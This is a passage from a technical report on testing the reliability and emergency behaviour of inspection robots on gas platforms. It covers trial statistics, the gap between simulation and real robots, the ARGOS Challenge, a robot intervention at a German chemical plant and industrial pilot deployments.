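Simulation is well suited to searching for unsafe behaviour because engineers can check what they find on a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports that Google's Gemini Robotics team found unsafe behaviour in a simulated world and then reproduced it on a real robot. Once the real robot has failed, the simulator's realism no longer matters, but it matters a great deal if the simulated robot never fails.

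### How many trials a claim needs

If a robot succeeds with probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent, it succeeds on all n trials with probability pⁿ. To claim a success rate of at least p with 95% confidence, engineers need enough failure-free trials to make that probability 5% or less:

$$p^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

| Claimed success rate | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
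|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Here 95% confidence means that a robot whose true success rate is below the claimed rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Allowing one failure increases the number of trials required by more than half. Engineers have to choose the permitted number of failures in advance, because extending the test each time the robot falls makes it too easy to pass.

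A good robot can also fail this test. One that succeeds on 99.9% of climbs still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299.

Most published robot trials are much smaller than this. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials support only the claim that a robot succeeds at least 83.2% of the time. (The survey uses a two-sided interval; the formula above gives 86%.) Engineers need about 356 trials of each robot to tell one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time.

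The most relevant hardware result for a gas platform comes from Ovinnikov and colleagues, who all work for ANYbotics. They added a second network to the walking controller's training to predict which terrain and disturbances will lead to tilting, badly folded legs or blows to the legs, so that the training program can spend more time on them. In trials of stair-climbing software for the explosion-protected ANYmal X, the robot's lower legs struck something in 33 of 50 trips up and down with the comparison controller and in none of 50 with the new one. This clear improvement matters for explosion protection because blows can damage the casing. But by the formula above, the true strike rate could still be nearly 6% of trips, and 50 clean trips do not show that the robot almost never falls.

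All these numbers assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous running can make robot trials resemble one another. If a team makes 30 climbs a day for ten days, all 30 climbs on a dry day test much the same thing. A rough correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of trials per day and ρ the correlation between results on the same day. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 climbs are worth only about 77 independent ones. If the robot never fails, they support a success rate of about 96% instead of 99%. Thirty days with ten climbs each would be better evidence, and would probably include more kinds of weather.

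### Failures too rare to test for

For a danger that is present throughout operation, engineers count hours instead of trials. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ per hour, 95% confidence requires about 3/λ hours without one:

| Claimed limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free hours | Robot-years of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 |
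| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 342 |

With one dangerous failure, the second figure rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 robot-years. A robot that makes two half-hour rounds a day would need more than 800 years to collect even the 300,000 hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing could confirm the extremely low failure rates required of flight-control software. They also argued that combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates doesn't solve the problem, because the programs must fail independently for the multiplication to be valid, and testing can't confirm independence at such low rates either. The same applies to a robot with two person detectors. If each misses one worker in 1,000, the pair would miss one in a million if their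 failures were independent, but could miss one in 1,000 if both miss the same workers, such as those who are crouching.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, if assessors start without any strong belief about the failure rate, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

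Bayesian methods, which combine test results with earlier beliefs, do not automatically need fewer tests. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on robot memory, uses a common version that treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand. After 299 successes in 299 trials, this version gives a 95% probability that the success rate is above 99%, almost the same as the classical result.

Assessors can reduce testing only if they start with a stronger belief. In conservative Bayesian inference, a later approach that Strigini helped to develop, they state part of their belief and assume the worst about the rest, much as Zhao and colleagues did for damage to the underwater vehicle. Suppose assessors already have confidence c that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶ per hour, and want to be 95% sure that it is at most 10⁻⁵. The worst case is a rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ if they are right and just above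 10⁻⁵ if they are wrong. The number of failure-free hours, t, then has to satisfy

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\; e^{(10^{-5}-10^{-6})\,t} \ge 19$$

since 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the method's weakness. The less testing it requires, the more the claim depends on the initial belief, which someone has to justify. For a short program of written rules, a proof and a strict development process might justify an initial belief of 90%. For a learned walking controller, it is hard to see what could justify that figure apart from more testing.

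Simulation could easily supply the hours. Ovinnikov and colleagues trained with 8,192 simulated robots at once, and that many robots running in real time would accumulate 300,000 hours in about a day and a half. The value of those hours as evidence depends on how closely simulated failures match real ones.

### How far simulation predicts the real robot

Simulators leave out things that affect how a real robot performs. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a simulated ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s, while the real one reached only about 3 m/s because its battery could not deliver enough current. The lower speed is harmless on an inspection round, but a weak battery could also slow the leg movements the robot needs to recover from a slip.

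A controller may also transfer well to a laboratory and still fail elsewhere. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), controllers from three training methods all walked on uneven and slippery laboratory floors, so those tests did not separate them. The researchers then fitted feet that were 3 kg heavier and behaved differently on contact. On rough ground, every controller from the standard method fell. Some controllers from a second method succeeded, as did all of those from the researchers' own method.

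Tests on robot arms give the clearest numbers, because engineers can repeat a tabletop task exactly. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five controllers on the same 45 arrangements of objects, both in simulation and on a cheap real arm. None of the controllers had trained on data from the real arm.

| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with learned grasping | 84% | 64% |
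| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The simulator ranked the controllers correctly but overestimated all of them, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Subtracting a fixed 20 points from each simulated score would have corrected the first controller's score but left GR00T's far too high. On one group of tasks, much of the gap arose because a plastic bin was much lighter in reality than in the simulator, so the real arm knocked it out of place. One wrong weight in a simulated platform, such as the weight of a loose grating panel, could cause a similar error.

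The first controller also had an advantage because its clock stopped while the language model was computing, which would not happen on a platform. Its median attempt took 197 seconds of real time, compared with 38 seconds for Galaxea.

Simulated results can also be worse than real ones. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a controller that stacked dishes in every real trial succeeded in only 34% of simulated ones. *DREAM* (2026) also underestimated real performance, although its simulated and real success rates had a correlation of at least 0.98 on both tasks. A duty holder therefore cannot assume that a simulated success rate is higher than the real one, or that it is lower.

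Simulation usually ranks controllers more reliably than it predicts their success rates. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) picked the better of two controllers in 8 of 9 comparisons, although its success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), which tested humanoid robots, the overall ranking was the same in simulation and on hardware, but two controllers swapped places on the cup-carrying task. With only ten hardware trials per task, that swap may have been due to chance.

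Faults in the simulator can distort even the ranking of controllers. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined errors in how a widely used simulator handles contact between objects. The controller that ranked first in the original version came fourth of five on the real robot. After repairs, the correlation between the simulated and real rankings rose from 0.40 to 0.97. But the best four controllers succeeded in 24, 23, 21 and 20 of 30 real trials, so repeating those trials might change the real ranking. Contact errors are a particular concern for legged robots because they make contact with the ground at every step.

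A correct ranking helps a manufacturer choose between two versions of a controller, but a duty holder usually has one robot to judge and needs to know how often it will fail. These studies also deal with failures that happen in a large share of trials. To check a simulator's prediction of one fall in 10,000 climbs, engineers would need tens of thousands of real climbs, which the simulation was supposed to replace.

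### Correcting simulated results with real trials

Engineers can still use an inaccurate simulator if they measure its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a method called SureSim that runs a small number of trials both in reality and in simulation. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

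$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average score f in N simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real score y and the simulated score in n paired trials. If the simulated score averages 80% over 700 trials, and the real score averages 12 points lower than the simulated score in 60 paired trials, the estimate is 68%.

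The method also gives a valid confidence interval around the estimate, however biased the simulator is. Badithela and colleagues tested it on an arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with 60 pairs in each case:

| Controller and test | Correlation in paired trials | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
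| General-purpose, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

In the first case, the interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. More simulation cannot narrow it indefinitely, because the 60 pairs limit how precisely anyone can estimate the simulator's error. In the last case, the simulator did not predict which real attempts would go well, so it added nothing.

A saving of a quarter is useful, but a 16-point interval is too wide to justify letting a robot climb above people. The guarantee also requires that the test conditions be drawn independently and at random from the conditions at work. Trials held only in August do not meet this requirement for a robot that will work in the North Sea all year.

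Another approach bounds the simulator's error in predicting the robot's motion, rather than its error in predicting the robot's success rate. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit, with a stated confidence, on how far simulated motion differs from average real motion in each state. Such a limit could be used in the reachability analysis described in the previous section. Methods like this generally work best where motion changes smoothly, so they suit a wheel on a flat floor better than a foot hitting the edge of a step.

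### Three methods on one handover

Formal verification, simulation and physical trials each cover different things, and disagreements between their results can reveal mistakes in any of the three. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, applied all three to BERT 2, a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot picks up the leg, holds it out and checks whether the person is looking at it, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. It should let go only if all three sensors confirm this in time. The target was 95% successful handovers for factory use and 60% for research.

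The first results differed widely:

| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | Almost 100% |
| Simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with ten people | 88 of 100 |

In the simulation, the robot sometimes dropped the leg before the person took it, which the formal model did not allow for. To find out which was right, the team had the real robot grasp and carry the leg 100 times without a person. It dropped the leg 3 times, so the formal model was wrong to leave out drops, but the simulator produced far too many.

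In the trials with people, drops caused only 2 of the 12 failures. In 7 others, the pressure sensor missed a gentle pull. In the remaining 3, the motion-tracking system briefly lost track of the table leg, so the robot did not register the person's hand on it. Seven of the 12 failures involved the same two of the ten participants, which is another reason not to treat all 100 trials as independent.

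The team gave the simulator more realistic weights and materials, occasional tracking errors, and simulated people who pulled as gently as 1 N instead of at least 5 N. With these changes, 439 of 500 runs succeeded, or 87.8%. In one run, the robot's control program crashed because it could not connect to the motion planner in time. This crash had not occurred in any physical trial.

When the team put the measured sensor error rates into the formal model, it still gave almost 100%. The model let each sensor try again and again until it gave the right answer, whereas the measured rates applied to a whole handover. With one reading per handover, and with drops and the crash included, the result was

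$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.88$$

The three methods now agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had adjusted both models using those same trials. The models' first predictions, 100% and 80%, were independent of the trials, and both were wrong. A fair test of the corrected models would be to predict the result for new people, or a different object, before running the trials. The list of mistakes was more valuable than the agreement: the missing drops, the endless retries and a crash that nobody had considered.

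The other requirements show how differently the methods covered the task:

| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not let go if the person is not ready | Always satisfied | Passed in all 53 relevant runs | Never tested |
| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | Broken in 63 of 500 runs | Broken in 20 of 98 trials |
| Move slowly within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never tested | Passed in all 90 relevant trials |

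(The text of the study gives 78 speed violations in the trials with people, but its results table lists 78 passes and 20 failures.)

The reassuring result in the first row has the weakest support. All the participants were cooperative and ready, so the trials could not show how often a sensor wrongly reports that a person is ready. The team set this error rate to zero in the formal model, and the simulation counted a person as ready whenever the sensors reported it. None of the three methods therefore tested whether a wrong reading could make the robot let go too early. A platform test would have the same gap if every worker had been told to stand clear.

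### Testing again after an update

Strictly speaking, a trial is evidence only about the version of the robot that was tested. If the robot fails on climb 250 and the manufacturer retrains the controller to fix the problem, the 249 earlier successes don't count toward the 299 climbs the new controller needs.

Training involves chance, so retraining can change a controller even when the engineers change nothing else. Ovinnikov and colleagues ran one of the training methods they compared six times, changing only the random starting numbers. The success rate on difficult simulated ground averaged 92.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, two controllers from the same simulator had fall rates of 18% and 45%. Test results from one training run therefore cannot replace tests of the next. According to *Physical AI*, changing the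 control rate or how much past sensor data the controller receives also makes it a different system to evaluate.

Frequent updates make it impractical to test for very rare failures. If the manufacturer releases a new controller every three months, 137 robots would have to run day and night without a dangerous failure to support the 10⁻⁵ limit before the next release. Testers can pool hours from several versions only if they can show that the updates did not make the robot worse.

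Small deteriorations are hard to detect on hardware. Engineers need roughly 2,300 trials of each version to reliably tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. Simulation is more useful here because the old and new versions can face exactly the same steps, gusts and sensor noise. If the new version succeeds in 50 scenarios where the old one fell, but falls in 40 where the old one succeeded, the average has improved. Engineers should still examine those 40 falls and repeat the worst on a real stair. They should also add every failure from earlier tests and site work to the set of test scenarios.

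After a controller update, tests of the battery, casing and emergency stop remain valid if those parts are unchanged and the new controller does not put more strain on them. On a flat deck, a separate scanner and brake may need only a short check if the robot still stops within the same distance. On stairs, where stopping safely depends on the controller, the manufacturer has to repeat most of the hardware trials. A duty holder can limit retesting by refusing automatic updates and accepting fewer, larger ones, but delaying an update that fixes a known fault is also risky.

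## Emergency response: requirements, staged trials and a real intervention

The right behaviour for a robot depends on what the platform and its crew are doing. Stopping when it meets a person is correct on an ordinary round, but during an evacuation it can block a stair.

### From gas detection to evacuation

*Industry Guidelines for the Management of Emergency Response for Offshore Installations* (2010), from OGUK, the British offshore industry's trade association, orders the stages of a response as detection, alarm, muster, assessment, evacuation and escape.

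On a gas platform, fixed detectors often start the emergency response. HSE's *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016) advises duty holders to set the alarm levels as low as they can without causing false alarms. A high enough reading triggers an emergency shutdown, automatically or through someone in the control room. Valves isolate the leaking section of the plant to limit how much gas can escape, and the gas left in that section may go to the flare to burn. The shutdown also cuts power to equipment that could ignite the gas.

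Meanwhile the general alarm sends people to their muster areas, where someone checks their names against a list. The person in command assesses the situation and decides whether everyone should leave. HSE prefers them to leave the way they normally travel, which on a large platform usually means by helicopter. If the helicopter cannot come, they use enclosed lifeboats, which should normally have places for 150% of the people on board, or 90 for a crew of 60. If evacuation fails, the last resort is escape, which may mean climbing down to the sea.

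British law specifies the alarm signals:

| Warning | Sound | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for evacuation | Continuous, varying pitch | Flashing yellow |
| Toxic gas | Continuous, steady pitch | Flashing red |
| Any other emergency | Intermittent, steady pitch | Flashing yellow |

### What the rules imply for a robot

The main British rules are the *Offshore Installations (Prevention of Fire and Explosion, and Emergency Response) Regulations 1995*. HSE publishes these legally binding regulations with a code of practice and guidance. If a duty holder is prosecuted and has not followed the code, it must show that it complied with the law in some other way. The guidance is normally optional. In Norway, Havtil's *§ 77 Handling hazard and accident situations* requires the responsible company to give the right notification immediately, to keep a hazardous situation from becoming an accident,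 and to be able to evacuate people quickly at all times.

All these rules place duties on companies, so any requirement for a robot is an inference from them, and a regulator might draw a different one.

The firmest inference is that a robot must not obstruct an escape route. The regulations that HSE reprints require the duty holder to keep routes to muster areas and evacuation points unobstructed. Many British safety duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", including the duty to keep these routes passable during an emergency. The duty to keep them unobstructed has no such qualification, so a duty holder would struggle to argue that keeping a parked robot off a stair costs too much. A walking robot is arguably no more of an obstruction than a walking person, but a robot that has stopped or fallen clearly is one.

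The robot has to recognise the alarm before it can get out of the way. Its microphone has to pick out three different signals from machinery noise, and a detector tested only on the intermittent one could miss the other two. Under HSE's code, places where people may not hear an alarm should have lights as well as sirens, and a microphone beside a compressor may miss the alarm too. The alarm system could also send the robot a radio message, but this fails when the link is down, so the robot probably needs both the microphone and the radio link.

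The 1995 Regulations set no time limit for robots, but they require the duty holder to set performance standards for its evacuation measures. A limit such as the 60 seconds in the model-checking example would fit among those standards. A real robot can use up that time for reasons the model left out. Hutter, Diethelm and colleagues report in *Towards a Generic Solution for Inspection of Industrial Sites* that an early ANYmal that lost its position on the map typically needed 20 to 100 seconds to find it again.

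The refuge bay should be outside the hazardous areas and clear of every escape route. Gas from a large leak can still spread beyond those areas, and HSE's code calls for the timely shutdown of systems that could ignite it. An emergency shutdown should therefore cut power to the bay's charger, and a robot without explosion protection should switch itself off once it reaches the bay. There is a stronger case for leaving an explosion-protected robot on, since the platform's gas detectors also have to keep working.

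Finally, the robot must not need rescuing. The duty holder's emergency plan should state that nobody goes back into a gas cloud to recover a machine, however expensive. British law obliges people on the platform to follow that plan where practicable, according to the explanatory note to the 1995 Regulations.

### Lost radio contact and the emergency stop

An emergency makes a lost radio link more likely, because the shutdown may cut power to the wireless network and a fire or explosion may destroy part of it. Engineers should therefore test how the robot responds when an alarm and a lost link occur together. The rules for handling both have to run on the robot itself, because a supervisor on shore may be unable to contact it during an emergency.

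The 2018 rule that sent ANYmal back to its starting point suits a platform in normal operation but not one being evacuated. A robot that loses its link should probably go to the nearest refuge bay instead, even if it has received no alarm, because a network failure may be the first sign of trouble.

The emergency stop stops the robot, whereas the emergency shutdown stops the platform's production. Bellicoso, Bjelonic and colleagues (2018), in *Advances in Real-World Applications for Legged Robots*, point out that neither blocking the joint motors nor switching them off stops a legged robot immediately. Their robot had several uncontrolled falls in competitions and survived them all, but such a fall might kill a worker underneath.

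The emergency stop also has to take priority over the alarm. If a worker stops the robot because it has trapped someone's leg, it must not start walking again when the siren sounds. But a worker who stops the robot on the stairs during an evacuation may leave it blocking them, so the crew needs to know in advance that letting it pass may be quicker.

The responses in this table are inferences from the rules above, and the checks are suggestions:

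| Event | Required response | Way of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot detects gas | Report the reading and place at once | Give the sensor test gas at several checkpoints |
| An alarm sounds | Recognise it and reach a refuge bay in the set time | Sound each signal at the noisiest points of the route |
| Someone approaches during an alarm | Let the person past, then clear the route | Have people walk towards the robot in a drill |
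| Route to the bay is blocked | Go to another bay or a marked passing place | Block each route in turn |
| Radio link fails | Follow the emergency rules without help | Cut the link along the route, with and without an alarm |
| Someone presses the emergency stop | Stop without falling and stay stopped | Press it in mid-stride on decks and stairs, with nobody below |
| Emergency shutdown | Go to the bay and power down if required | Send the shutdown signal and check that the charger is dead |
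| Fire-fighting water starts | Keep working long enough to reach the bay | Spray the robot, then time its walk |
| Robot breaks down on the route | Leave room to pass and need no rescuer | Lay it in the narrowest places and time people passing |

HSE's code requires duty holders to exercise the emergency plan often enough that they can rely on it, and the robot can take part in these drills. If it behaves correctly in 52 weekly drills, and the drills are independent, the formula for failure-free trials supports a success rate of about 94%. Drills always held at the same time of the week, while the robot is charging, would provide almost no evidence of how it behaves on a stair.

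### Withdrawing the robot or keeping it at the leak

A robot near a gas leak could be the best available source of information. Fixed detectors measure gas only where they are installed, and an explosion may have destroyed the nearest ones. Under HSE's code, duty holders should plan for the loss of detectors. HSE's guidance includes monitoring the extent of an emergency as part of controlling it, and lists sending key personnel to determine what to do as one control measure. If a robot can go in their place, withdrawing it may put someone in danger.

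The journalist Elaine Maslin reports that the oil company Total, now TotalEnergies, expected its inspection robots to be able to work at the site of a hydrocarbon leak. But in the second round of the company's robot competition, robots had to reach a safe zone in an emergency and warn a person (TotalEnergies, 2016). A robot can't be at the leak and in the safe zone at the same time, so someone has to decide where it goes first.

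Explosion protection alone does not establish that a robot is safe to operate during a gas leak. In Zone 2, where gas is present for at most about 0.1% of the year, a fault that produces a spark at a random moment would coincide with gas no more than about once in a thousand times. During a leak, the robot is standing in the gas, and the same fault would very probably ignite it. Such a fault is unlikely in any given half hour, but an explosion while people are still mustering could kill many of them.

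On a crewed platform, the robot should probably withdraw by default. It can transmit its latest gas readings and images on the way, and it could go on measuring from the bay if its certificate allows. Once everyone has mustered and the routes are clear, the person in command could send it back, accepting that it may not return. The decision to send it back would then depend on information the robot cannot get, such as whether two people are still missing.

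The default could be different on an empty platform, where nobody needs the stairs and the only other way to get information may be to send a crew. An explosion would still destroy the plant and could endanger a nearby ship, so the duty holder has to decide in advance at what gas level the robot must leave.

### The ARGOS Challenge

Total tried out many of these situations in the ARGOS Challenge, a competition it ran with the French National Research Agency. ARGOS stands for Autonomous Robot for Gas and Oil Sites. Kohlbrecher and von Stryk, in *From RoboCup Rescue to Supervised Autonomous Mobile Robots for Remote Inspection*, report 31 proposals from 15 countries, from which the organisers chose five teams in 2014. (Hutter and colleagues date the choice to 2013.)

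| Team | Countries | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-K | Japan | Tracked |
| ARGONAUTS | Austria and Germany | Tracked |
| FOXIRIS | Spain and Portugal | Tracked |
| LIO | Switzerland | Four-legged (ANYmal) |
| VIKINGS | France | Tracked |

The three rounds took place in June 2015, April 2016 and March 2017 on a mock platform at Lacq in south-western France. Total wanted a robot weighing less than 100 kg that could patrol by itself, climb between floors and hand over control to a person at any time. The second round added stairs. For the third, according to Maslin, Total mostly tested existing abilities more thoroughly instead of demanding new ones. It also changed the site so that it no longer matched the model in the robots' software.

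TotalEnergies' *ARGOS Challenge* (2017), a diary of the final, covers one team's experience each day:

| Day | Tests | What happened to the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two autonomous missions, in heavy rain | AIR-K's robot was not yet waterproof. It needed several remote interventions |
| 2 | Two floors, gravel and obstacles | ARGONAUTS' robot would not climb a long wooden ramp. The team took control for a couple of minutes |
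| 3 | Two heat sources, an ultrasonic gas leak, moved gauges | LIO's robot fell, then finished the mission |
| 4 | General alarm, two Wi-Fi cuts, two simulated gas leaks, a person in the way | FOXIRIS' robot made navigation errors and reported the sun as a hot spot several times |
| 5 | Emergency stop, Wi-Fi disruption, barrels, hoses and ditches, simulated heavy rain | Water disabled one of the electronic systems on VIKINGS' robot. The team finished by remote control |

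If a robot mistakes the sun for a heat source on site, it raises a false alarm that someone has to check. After a few sunny days, the control room may stop taking the robot's warnings seriously. A gas platform's flare could also cause similar false alarms at night.

The water failure is more worrying because the simulated rain also represented a fire-fighting system, which starts just when the robot should be leaving. VIKINGS' robot ran on tracks, so it stayed upright and a person could still drive it. A legged robot would fall where it stood if it lost a circuit it needed for balance.

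Radio was unreliable even without deliberate cuts. Kris Kydd, who led the robotics work at Total, said at an industry event reported by Maslin that the site had Wi-Fi black spots, although it measured only 15 m by 15 m and the control cabin was 10 m away. He concluded that Total needed to move to a mobile-phone network. A real platform has far more steel to block the signal.

The robot also had to go into standby when it detected a person, which could leave it blocking the way out during an alarm. The diary lists the alarm and the person among the same day's tests, but not whether they occurred together. A duty holder most needs to see the robot tested with both at once.

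LIO's robot could not have followed the standby rule quickly anyway. Hutter and colleagues report that it checked whether an obstacle was a person only within 2 m, and that the check took a few seconds. If the check took three seconds, the separation formula gives a separation distance of about 7.6 m for a robot walking at 0.5 m/s and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s. Treating every obstacle as a person until the check is complete would avoid most of this delay. Current computers also run person-detection networks much faster.

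Some of the design choices are still useful. ARGONAUTS' robot was the same at both ends, so it could reverse out of a narrow passage without turning round. Its team rehearsed in a simulator with metal beams added to imitate structural damage. LIO's software could plan a new path in real time when the mission changed or an emergency began.

ARGONAUTS won the competition after coming second in the first two rounds. TotalEnergies' *The ARGONAUTS robot wins the ARGOS Challenge!* (2017) gives the jury's reasons, including technical maturity, precise positioning, quick switching between autonomous and remote control, and an explosion-protection certificate obtained before the final. Neither this article nor the diary gives scores, and the diary does not report how any robot responded to the general alarm or the emergency stop.

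The competition was a good way to find faults because Total chose the tests, the teams had little warning of what they would involve, and real weather made them harder. But the competition is poor evidence that any of the robots was dependable in an emergency. Even a robot with a perfect final would have made only a handful of attempts, and the accounts mention one person in a robot's way but no crowds on stairs.

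### A real intervention at a German chemical plant

In November 2024, a fire damaged a chemical plant in Germany. Two weeks later, staff found a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas in a damaged reactor. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from the Field* how a robot made the reactor safe. Their group at the Technical University of Darmstadt had also developed the autonomous functions of the ARGONAUTS robot.

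The company stopped production and kept people about 200 m away. It planned to fill the reactor with an inert gas to reduce the danger of an explosion, but a person or robot first had to turn a valve next to the reactor by at least 45 degrees. Turning it could detonate any sensitive residue inside. The upper floor might also collapse, and the air might contain hydrochloric acid.

The team chose a Telerob Telemax Hybrid, a tracked robot with an arm, because it was precise enough for the valve and small enough for people to carry up the narrow stairwell, where driving it would have been very difficult. The paper does not explain who carried it or how near they came to the reactor, though it gives the ban on entering the building as one reason the team could not set up a Wi-Fi network. It is therefore unclear how completely the robot kept people out of danger.

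Before the mission, the operators practised on a similar valve in another building. The real valve was 1.5 m above the floor and about 1 m away horizontally. The robot could have reached it by raising itself on its flippers, but it might have tipped over, so the plant's locksmith shop made an extension for the arm with a loop of metal rope at the end. The loop could pull the lever even if the arm was slightly out of position, whereas a rigid gripper would have needed an exact grasp and path. The team marked the tip with yellow tape to make it visible in poor light, and fixed the tool firmly to the gripper because dropping it could have set off the explosion.

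The operators drove the robot from a safe position more than 200 m away, using two radio repeaters on nearby roofs. They had three camera views and a display of the robot's joint positions. The short approach took about 10 minutes because they had to steer around debris in the dark. A member of the plant's crisis team watched with them, confirmed that they had found the right reactor and helped them choose the right valve. Debris and pipes got in the way of the arm, but the loop opened the valve.

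An indoor drone was supposed to provide a second view, but its radio signal could not get through the building, so the fire brigade called off the flight. Another drone filmed a flow meter from outside, and the footage confirmed that the inert gas was moving. This check was useful because it did not depend on the robot's cameras, and because the valve lever might have turned without letting any gas through.

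The group had built a research module for this robot with a laser scanner, thermal cameras and software to help explore buildings. They removed it before the mission because it needed Wi-Fi, which they could not set up over that distance in the time available, and because it had no protection against water or corrosive gas. Lichtenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that research software is often less reliable than commercial products. The damage to the robot's seals and tracks suggests that removing the module was sensible.

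They argue that automatic travel to a chosen point would have been especially useful, since everyone knew where the reactor was. That is plausible for the 10-minute drive, but the mission did not test it. Fire also changes a building, so the software would have had to recognise burnt and deformed objects that rarely appear in training data. A collision could have caused an explosion.

The mission shows that a remotely controlled robot can do a delicate task in a badly damaged plant, at least with good preparation and people who know the site. It gives almost no information about how often such attempts succeed. By the formula for failure-free trials, one success in one attempt supports only a success rate of at least 5%, and teams may be less likely to write up missions that fail. The mission provides no evidence for autonomous behaviour, since people controlled the robot throughout.

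The intervention also took place in easier conditions than a platform emergency, because the team had time to rehearse and make a tool, and everyone could stay 200 m away. Offshore, a 200 m radius would usually cover the whole platform, so the crew would have to leave first. A robot kept on the platform would then have to do the job with the tools it already had.

A single mission is better evidence about problems than about reliability, because one occurrence is enough to show that a problem exists. Steel-reinforced walls blocked the radio signals at this plant. A duty holder can check its own platform for the same weakness by driving the robot through every room with the normal wireless network switched off.

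## Site pilots, operating records and accident reports

Some faults appear only after weeks of ordinary work. *Meet Your New Offshore Robotic Co-workers* (Maslin, 2021) reports that grated floors at one of Total's onshore test sites destroyed a robot's tracks within three weeks. Improved tracks withstood the grating, but a new anti-slip floor with a surface like sandpaper then wore them down. A five-day competition would probably not have revealed either problem.

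### Pilots on platforms and in plants

The Taurob Inspector, the robot with the worn tracks, was a commercial successor to the machine that won the ARGOS Challenge. In August 2020 Total took one to K5, a Dutch gas production platform, for a week of autonomous missions and checks for corrosion. The team learned that a robot there would have to open doors because the platform has wind shields.

Total planned a larger project of up to 18 months on the Alwyn platform in the North Sea and at the onshore Shetland Gas Plant, according to Offshore Technology. Robots were to work among people, and offshore staff were to run them without a robotics expert on site. In November 2020 two robots went to Shetland for a planned 12 months of autonomous rounds in a gas-dehydration unit, supervised only by Total's staff. This is a good design for a reliability trial, because a manufacturer's engineer on site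 tends to fix small problems before anyone counts them. But Maslin's article came out nine months into the trial and gives no figures for rounds, failures or encounters with people. Total does not seem to have published results from either site since.

The Malaysian oil company Petronas tested the four-legged ANYmal C in September 2020 on a platform 200 km offshore. The robot had no explosion protection, so Petronas chose a platform free of hydrocarbons. Over three weeks the robot read gauges, recorded the sound of a pump and recharged itself. It also climbed 36 narrow steps at 45 degrees in a wind of about 17 knots, inspected three points on the third floor and came down again. Petronas says the robot repeated this trip successfully "a few times". This is evidence that the robot can manage steep stairs in wind, but even five trips without a failure would show only that its success rate is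 at least about 55%, at 95% confidence.

In Abu Dhabi, the state oil company ADNOC uses a Taurob robot to look for gas leaks and hot spots at its Taweelah Gas Compression Plant, according to Zawya. The robot works in a live plant, so the conditions are more realistic than on the Petronas platform. ADNOC calls the deployment successful but gives no figures for operating hours, failures or interventions.

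Aker BP's 2026 pilot has the clearest stated criteria. The company is trying out a Taurob robot on Fenris, a new Norwegian platform without a permanent crew, which people reach by gangway from a ship. According to Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform*, Aker BP will assess reliability and availability, usability offshore and onshore, costs against benefits, and the effect on health, safety and the environment. It also intends to look closely at what does not work. The article gives no pass marks for these criteria, and without them any level of performance could be called reliable.

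| Pilot | Length | Evidence about working beside people |
|---|---|---|
| K5 | 1 week | None reported |
| Petronas platform | 3 weeks | None reported |
| Shetland | 12 months planned | Potentially the best, but no published results |
| Alwyn | Up to 18 months planned, with Shetland | An aim of the project, but no published results |
| Taweelah | Continuing | None reported |
| Fenris | Not stated | At most, some about occasional visitors |

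Fenris will not start production until the third quarter of 2027, and Aker BP sensibly chose the period before then because the risks should be manageable. But if the robot makes a thousand rounds there without hurting anyone, the main reason may be that very few people were present.

### How many robots are at work

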